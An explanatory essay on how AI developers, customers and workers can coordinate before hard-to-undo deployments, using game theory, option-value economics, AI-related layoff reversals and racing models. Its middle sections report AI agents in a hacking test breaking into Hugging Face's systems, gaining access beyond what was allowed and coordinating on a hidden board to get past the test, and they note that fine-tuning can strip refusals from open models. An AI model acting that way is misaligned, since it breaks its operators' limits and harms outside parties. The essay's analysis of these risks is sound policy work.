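# How AI developers, their customers and affected workers can coordinate before deployments that are hard to undo

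## The parties and the problem they share

Some decisions about artificial intelligence are easy to make but hard to reverse. A company that publishes a model's learned parameters cannot recall the copies. A firm that replaces its claims handlers with software may be unable to rehire them if the software works poorly. Coordination before deployment means that the people who make these decisions and the people affected by them find out what the others intend and, where it helps, agree to hold back together while that can still make a difference. Deployment here includes a developer's use of a model in its own research, which the public may never see.

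### Who decides, and what each can see

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They decide when to start training a model, whether to let it help build the next one, and when and in what form to release it. Each sees its own test results before anyone else, but knows much less about its rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. A competitor deciding whether to match the delay cannot check those dates either.

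A developer that waits alone mostly loses its competitive position. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is the company's own estimate of its sacrifice. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but the rise is weak evidence of whether investors shared that estimate because, as Tech Trenches conceded, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

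A customer is any business, public body or person that uses a developer's model. Business customers choose how deeply to build a model into their operations and whether to replace staff with it. They know their own work and budgets, but they generally do not know when the developer will change or withdraw the model, or whether competitors are about to cut their payrolls. If only one firm delays replacing staff, it may go on paying wages while a competitor sells the same service for less. Customers have some influence over developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who has an interest in the matter, claimed that rivals copy a responsible practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic, and that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect.

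Affected workers, whose tasks or jobs a customer or developer hands to AI, have the least say in the decision. They can bargain, retrain, leave, or decline to help with the handover. They often know exceptions and workarounds that no manual records, and they may be the last to learn what the employer has planned. A worker who puts off retraining in the hope that the employer will hold off on AI loses time, and one who alone refuses to help with the handover may be dismissed first. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) listed proposals Amodei made in June for these workers, including data on AI-related job loss, wage insurance, and tax incentives for keeping staff. Wage insurance pays out after the job is gone, and of these measures only the tax incentives directly affect the employer's decision to dismiss.

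### A game for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a model ready to help build its successor. Without seeing the other's choice, each must choose whether to wait for more safety work or go ahead. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to A and B, in that order.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

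If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by going ahead. A does better by going ahead either way, and B can reason in the same way, so both go ahead and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by waiting. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies in July.

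The developer that goes ahead alone might get 2.5 instead of 4, with the other numbers unchanged. This could be because it would share in the damage from an accident, or because customers would shun it.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A goes ahead** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A now does better to wait as well, since 3 beats 2.5. If B goes ahead, A still does better to go ahead, since 2 beats 1. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to wait if it is confident that the others will.

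Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. Waiting is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, to A, and going ahead is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Waiting is better for A when *p* is above two thirds. So two developers that would both rather wait can still end up racing because each puts the other's chance of waiting at 50%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for waiting and 2 + 2*p* for going ahead, a gap of 1 whatever the value of *p*. A would go ahead even if certain that B would wait. So meetings, public promises and inspections achieve nothing unless somebody penalizes going ahead. This is why a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement, while an assurance game mainly needs confidence that the other party will wait. A penalty of 1.5 on whoever goes ahead alone reduces the 4 to 2.5 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game,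 so the parties then mainly need confidence. If the penalty fell on everyone who went ahead, alone or not, waiting would be the better choice in every case and confidence would no longer matter.

Reducing the loss to a party that waits while the other races also helps. If that party's payoff in the assurance game rises from 1 to 1.5, A needs only to believe that B is more likely than not to wait. Coordination is harder with more players. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of waiting, and a single rival that races is enough to remove the benefit of waiting. The chance that all four wait is about 66%, just short of the two thirds required when the payoff is 1.

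Business Standard described a slowdown as a choice that may look rational if every major developer follows it but becomes hard to sustain for a company that believes a rival is still accelerating. That is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, though the latter is a popular label. Developers' public statements cannot settle which game they are in, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by persuading its rival to wait (it gets 4 instead of 2). What a company gives up while its rivals are still moving is better evidence.

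The tables also leave out customers and workers, although the outcome affects them too. Two developers could each get their 3 in a way that leaves a hospital without a tool it was counting on. Two employers deciding whether to replace staff may face a problem with the same structure, and a table of their choices would leave out the staff.

### What coordination is not

In August, M.G. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared a slowdown among AI companies to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race. When officials show the flag, every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, so no one loses a place by being cautious. Siegler admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

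A developer that pauses unilaterally may be overtaken by its competitors. OpenAI's halt to its own training after the July incident described below and Anthropic's six-week delay were both unilateral. Either may have been sensible, but neither obliged anyone else to do anything.

Regulation binds even companies that would not coordinate voluntarily. Lawfare quoted Amodei's distinction between voluntary actions by companies and government actions "that bind everyone". Voluntary coordination can be quicker to arrange than a law and can help prepare for one, but a developer that stays out remains free to race. Governments can also support voluntary coordination by convening companies or by supplying a penalty that the companies could not lawfully impose on each other.

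Collusion is the hardest to distinguish from coordination, because both can involve competitors agreeing to hold back a product. They differ in purpose and effect. Colluding firms restrict competition to raise their own profits at their customers' expense, whereas the case for a safety agreement is that no firm can remove the danger by itself. Good intentions do not guarantee that an agreement is legal, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. An agreement to wait also gives up some of the benefits of competition for as long as it lasts. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

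### How the question became urgent in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production systems. Within a week OpenAI said the system was its own and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). The system was made up of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and for the test it had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. Business Standard reported that the agents used communication channels without permission, gained unintended internet access and compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

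OpenAI announced on 29 July that it had brought in outside reviewers (OpenAI, 2026). One was METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's findings that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, trying to work out how to get past the test. Anthropic reported the same month that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three cases.

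The incident changed what some of the people in charge were willing to say. Axios reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He and others use "pacing" to mean keeping capability growth slow enough for safety work to keep up. That summer, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for government help in building the tools for pacing.

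Amodei made the fullest case on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And the Hugging Face agents had shown a degree of misalignment, or pursuit of goals their makers did not intend, that he thought could be catastrophic in more capable systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. That figure is a forecast and not a measurement, and he gave it as a worry. He proposed three steps:

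1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also answered an objection he had once found persuasive, that developers would not know what to do with the extra time. In 2023, he wrote, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but current ones provide ample material for study. He did set a limit, warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democratic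 countries slow down by more than their lead over China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The replies came within nine hours. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Berkowitz described this as the four biggest AI labs endorsing a slower pace, which is fair, though they had promised little. Altman pledged that OpenAI would take in evaluators too and said it need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hassabis tied his support to his own plan for an industry standards body, and Musk tied his to his idea that competitors should review one another's models before release.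 None of them named a training run or a release that he would hold back if the others did.

Developers would have no collective-action problem, and no need for a joint slowdown, if each could be relied on to hold back whenever its own test results warranted it. In a post that Berkowitz quoted, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that a refusal would expose them as seeking rules that favour large companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, one would expect even a sincere developer to refuse to slow down alone.

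Some cooperation was already under way. On 16 September, Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. On 29 September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress for legislation, and Altman and Brockman were asking for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

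### Four questions for any claimed agreement

Readers can test each new announcement of this kind by asking whom it binds, to what, until when, and who checks. The White House accord is a good one to practise on because officials and companies met on 3 December 2026 to set dates for it, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the result.

- **Whom does it bind?** The companies at the meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary, so "bind" is generous. No Chinese developer was there, and neither customers nor affected workers had a seat.
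- **To what?** Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The published milestones do not require anyone to delay a training run or a release.
- **Until when?** The dates say when the duties begin. The White House gave no date or test result that would end them.
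- **Who checks?** An auditor whom the company hires, and a committee of the company's own board, which "will aim to" meet by 31 January to review compliance.

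## Deciding which choices are hard to undo

Holding back is hard, and persuading others to hold back is harder, so it makes sense to save the effort for choices that nobody can easily reverse. A developer that dislikes how a chatbot update behaves can restore the old version the same day, and one that retired a popular model too early can usually bring it back, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Most choices lie somewhere in between, so the parties considering a halt need a way to tell which choices justify one.

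### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open. If someone leaves a valley alone, they can still dam it later, but if they flood it and then learn how much people valued it, they cannot get it back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that it can therefore be right to postpone a project that would do more good than harm on average, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before making it.

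Suppose a deployment has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 100. The expected value of deploying now is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40. If waiting one period would reveal the outcome, the developer could wait and deploy only in the good case. The expected value would then be 0.7 × 100, or 70, which a 10% discount for the delay reduces to 63. Waiting is therefore worth 23 more than deploying now, even though deploying now would also be profitable on average.

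If the developer learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would be worth only 36, which is the original 40 less 10%. So the delay lowers the value by 4, and the information raises it by 27, to 63.

The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Acting now | Waiting one period |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a bad deployment | 40 | 63 |
| The developer can withdraw a bad deployment at a loss of only 10 | 67 | 63 |
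| Nobody can undo it, and a rival takes half the gain from whoever waits | 40 | 31.5 |
| Nobody can undo it, and the rival waits too | 40 | 63 |

In the second row, acting now is worth 70 − 0.3 × 10, or 67, so the developer should go ahead and withdraw the product if it turns out badly. Waiting becomes the better choice once withdrawal costs more than about 23. In the third row, the developer does better to act now, even though it knows waiting would be wiser, because a rival would take too much of the gain in the meantime. This happens when the rival would take more than about 37%. If the developer and its rival both agree to wait, waiting is worth 63 again.

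That makes the situation an assurance game, as long as a developer that goes ahead alone still gets only 40. If it also gained more than 23 of what the other developer loses, it would do better going ahead alone than if both waited, and the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Higher stakes make waiting more attractive relative to acting now. If the good outcome were a gain of 160 and the bad one a loss of 240, acting now would still be worth 40, but waiting would be worth about 101, because a developer that waits avoids the loss. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves a similar result for firms adopting AI. When future progress becomes harder to predict but its average stays the same, waiting becomes more valuable but immediate full deployment does not.

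All of this assumes that the information arrives while the choice is still open. David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it often comes too late, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, light-water nuclear reactors gained an early lead over other designs, which made it costly to switch when safety worries grew in the 1970s.

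### A procedure for sorting choices

These ideas suggest five steps for anyone facing a choice about AI.

1. Describe the situation one would want back if things went badly, and estimate the money, time and consent from others needed to restore it. Compare that with what the choice is likely to gain.
2. Work out who would pay. Suppose the developer in the example bears only a fifth of the loss of 100 and outsiders bear the rest. Acting now is then worth 70 − 0.3 × 20, or 64, to the developer, which beats waiting. It is still worth only 40 to everyone together. A developer's own estimate is therefore a poor guide when most of the damage would fall on others.
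3. Estimate when reversal will become much more expensive, and when useful evidence will arrive. If the evidence comes first, it may be safe to go ahead and keep watch. If it comes second, the party has to decide before it knows.
4. Look for a smaller step that would produce much of the same evidence and that the party could still take back.
5. If waiting still looks better, check whether it remains better when rivals go ahead.

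A party that passes the fifth check can wait on its own. If waiting benefits it only when its rivals wait too, as in the last two rows of the table, it needs an agreement with them. Many choices will never get that far, because they are easy to reverse or a smaller step will do.

### Open weights, successors and agents

An open-weight release is the clearest case of a choice that nobody can undo. A developer can delete the files from its own page but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot roll back copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and so has little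 reason to exaggerate the problem.

Open models are also hard to repair. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, but the publisher of an open model depends on people installing the new version. The publisher also loses control of the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove the refusals, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never had, but a user can still supply the missing information later.

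An open release can't be undone once the first people have downloaded the model, and those harmed by misuse bear the consequences of a mistake. Some open releases may still be worth the risk. If people can already get the same capability cheaply elsewhere, one more model adds little danger, and the chance of a bad outcome may be far below the 30% in the example. Open models also let outside researchers check developers' claims and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises. However, small additions to risk can build up over many releases that each looked acceptable.

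Developers can take a smaller first step before publishing a model's weights. Tse and colleagues recommend full release only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after others had modified the model. They suggest restricted or staged access for a riskier model. If a model crosses a danger threshold agreed in advance, they recommend not releasing it until the developer has re-evaluated it. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then more users got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights was as irreversible as any other open release, but Z.AI had more evidence by then.

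Using a new model to build its successor is harder to judge, because no single moment makes it irreversible. The developer still holds the weights and can stop work at any time. But if the developer discovered that the model had been pursuing its own goals, it would want a successor free of that model's influence. By then the model may have written training code, produced training data and designed the tests the successor has to pass. The developer might have to go back to an older version and repeat months of work.

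The work needed to undo a model's contributions to its successor depends on whether the developer kept records of what the model did and still employs people who can do the job without it. The cost is likely to rise with each generation, as every new model helps to build the next. The developer would pay for the retraining, but outsiders would share the danger if it decided that retraining was too expensive. They would also find it hard to tell how much the model had contributed, because the work takes place inside the company. A developer can keep a clean earlier version at little cost. Pausing to check the model's contributions before starting the next generation takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead, so developers may need an agreement on pausing.

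An operator can withdraw an agent's access to outside systems in minutes by cancelling its passwords, but what the agent has already done may be hard to undo. The operator cannot unsend an email or retrieve data that others have copied. Hugging Face had to deal with the damage from the July break-in, although it had not chosen to run OpenAI's test.

It therefore makes more sense to sort an agent's individual actions by how hard they are to undo than to sort whole systems. Reading a public web page leaves little to undo. A bank may be able to reverse a mistaken payment if somebody notices quickly. Software that an agent publishes for others to install may spread too widely to be recalled. The operator can let the agent read freely and require a person's approval before it pays or publishes anything. This slows the agent only at those points, so most operators could do this without waiting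 for their competitors.

### Dismissing experienced staff

Dismissals can be hard to reverse. An employer can advertise a job again the week after abolishing it, but usually wants back the knowledge and goodwill of the people who left. Three well-known reversals show how much the difficulty can vary.

IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reported that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service roles in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot that, it said, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*, the Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts, admitted that the roles had not been redundant and apologised to the staff. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered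 employee layoffs* reported that the 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. The bank could recover the roles because it acted within weeks. If the union was right, the bank could have avoided the mistake by first asking the staff who answered the calls.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a weaker example of undoing an AI deployment than its fame suggests, because it changed its mind about customer service without restoring the jobs it had shed. In early 2024 it launched a chatbot that it claimed could do the work of more than 700 full-time agents, which The Independent turned into 700 workers replaced. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting people again, but as freelance remote agents who would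 eventually replace outsourced ones. Its own workforce kept shrinking. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* put it at about 3,000, down from around 7,000 in 2022, and reported that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

The carmaker Ford had not preserved its experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left, according to Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president cited in Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*. Over three years, the company brought in or promoted 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and correct AI tools that were missing faults. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In June 2026 the company ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth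 a year earlier.

Ford could not undo its years of recalls, and its chief operating officer could not say when recalls would start to fall. But it would be wrong to blame AI for all of this. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford has not said it dismissed all 350 workers because of AI, and the company credits AI with part of the improvement.

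Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Companies do not always publicise them, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News. Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, surveyed about 2,000 American hiring managers. The share whose organisations had cut a role because of AI and then refilled it was 32% according to IBTimes UK, and about 29% according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*. Of those who had rehired, 40% said one reason was that AI could not replace knowledge of the organisation.

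A company that refills a role after a layoff may not get the same worker back. Jacobs reported in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that about 5.3% of laid-off workers later returned to the same employer, based on data from the analytics firm Visier on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies. The figure covers layoffs of every kind and does not show how many people the companies asked back. Workers' terms may be a bigger obstacle than their willingness to return. In a survey by SHL, which sells employment tests, only 6.6% of American workers said they would refuse to return under any circumstances, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise and 43% would want a written guarantee of job security, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*.

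Staff cuts become harder to undo over time, as the people who left find other work and their knowledge goes out of date. An employer can keep its options open by running the new system alongside the existing staff before deciding about their jobs. In Tewari's model, a pilot is better than waiting when the skills the firm gains from it are worth more than it costs, and the firm can lose no more than that cost. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the model leaves out competitors, whose payroll cuts can make it hard for the firm to keep paying for both the software and the staff.

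### When waiting does the damage

Delay can also cause harm that can't be undone. If a new model would speed up the discovery of a treatment, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die during the wait. The 10% discount in the example doesn't capture this loss, because the discount only accounts for benefits that arrive late, not for benefits that some patients never receive. Their loss has to be subtracted from the 63, and if it is worth more than 23, acting now is better even though a bad deployment can't be undone.

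This is a serious objection to a general halt, but its strength depends on what the parties hold back. Withholding a finished diagnostic tool from hospitals may directly cause deaths. Delaying the training of a general-purpose model by six weeks harms patients only to the extent that the model would have sped up their treatment, which is very hard to estimate. Parties to a halt can also exempt uses where delay is deadly and the product is easy to withdraw.

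Another objection is that waiting may teach people nothing. Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information comes with time, whether or not the project goes ahead. But some effects of AI may show up only in use. Gans (2024) argued in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that where regulators learn from real-world adoption, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. One question that adoption could help answer is whether AI will replace workers, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper.

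In the example, waiting without learning is worth 36, which is less than acting is worth. But even a 15% chance that the wait will settle the question makes waiting the better choice. Gans's argument is also stronger when adoption is reversible, so it supports a customer trying out a chatbot more than a developer publishing a model's weights.

Other economists favour gradual adoption over rushing or stopping. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) found in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that when society learns about the risks over time, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage grows in line with the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose.

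*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from use and from the passage of time. In the model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and the firm may care less than society does about the harm. A regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows or wants gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The firm can still learn from use, and slower side effects have time to appear between steps. But the model has only one firm and a regulator who can enforce the cap, while developers that want to pace themselves have rivals and no such regulator.

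## Working out why developers do not slow down alone

A developer cannot tell whether waiting is worthwhile without some idea of what its rivals will do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want it.

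Economists and others have built models to answer that question. These models can show how dangerous AI would have to be before a company that cared only about its own payoff would slow down, and what would tempt it to speed up again. They cannot show how dangerous AI actually is, or whether Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They made four assumptions:

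- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
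- If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to a rival, where *e* is the teams' enmity, so the cut adds *εse*/*μ* to the team's expected payoff. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

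Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes things worse because a team that learns it is weak also learns that it can win only by skimping on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the second team is close behind. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that lack this knowledge.

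Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

None of this is a good argument for secrecy between developers that want to coordinate. Each team in the model chooses its safety level once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then slow down too. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

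### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, after Amodei's call for pacing, the same two economists published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents a model in which two firms can respond to each other. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds.

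A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the firms move when they race. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck already. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit grows at a rate *α* for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate *β* for each unit of its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain if they advance together. They care only about profit, which they discount at a rate *r*.

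Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, there is no danger and each firm's profit grows at *g*(*α* − *β*). For every unit of current profit, that is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). If both race, profit grows faster, at *α* − *β*, but the firms move above the threshold. A constant hazard *λ* works like extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)). Pacing pays at least as much as racing when

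*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*), which simplifies to *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that a firm gives up when both slow down. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If time is in years, joint pacing beats joint racing once the risk of disaster from racing reaches about 5% a year. When the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

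A firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by the other's. When only one slows, it loses growth while its rival keeps advancing, so its loss is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.15 in the example. The two cutoffs create three regions. The table adds a discount rate of 0.2, and all the inputs are invented.

| Effective hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can last |
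|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (below 0.05) | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.10 (between 0.05 and 0.15) | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 (above 0.15) | 3.3 | 6.7 | Pacing |

An outcome lasts if neither firm can do better by changing its own plan, and in the middle region this is true of both outcomes. Both firms would prefer to pace, but if one will race forever, it will push the frontier above the threshold whatever the other does. The other firm would lose profit by slowing down and would gain at most a short period of safety.

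Using different inputs, Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that is slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will also settle into pacing after catching up, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing on is worth 0.3448, so the leader keeps racing even though the difference is small.

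A higher hazard makes pacing easier to sustain, because there is more to lose. So does faster safety research, because firms then give up less by keeping to the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06. But firms may start pacing too late. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, they have to pause and remain exposed to the hazard until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.10 in the example, they would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 2.3 years. Otherwise each would do better to keep racing.

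### When rivals cannot see internal progress

In the analysis so far, each firm can always see the other's capability. Real developers finish AI models and use them internally before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what a firm has deployed.

A firm can now promise to pace itself but race in secret. By the time its rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too. In the middle region, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the inputs above, the maximum lag is about four years at a hazard of 0.10 and about eight months at 0.06, just above the lower cutoff. Openness about internal work is therefore most useful where the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing. No amount of openness will sustain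 pacing at a hazard below 0.05, and above 0.15 pacing can last however long the lag is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside a developer could shorten the lag. The case for such evaluators may be stronger than their model implies, because the model assumes that a system does no harm until the firm deploys it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in an internal test.

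However, a little more openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, which the same economists published in July, stopping is permanent and a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If it travels a little faster, each firm may be tempted to let the other stop first, because it will soon learn that its rival has stopped and can then stop too. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the firms moderately trust each other, this temptation can destroy an agreement to stop immediately. Still faster news restores the agreement, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to respond quickly.

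### Separating the prize from the shared danger

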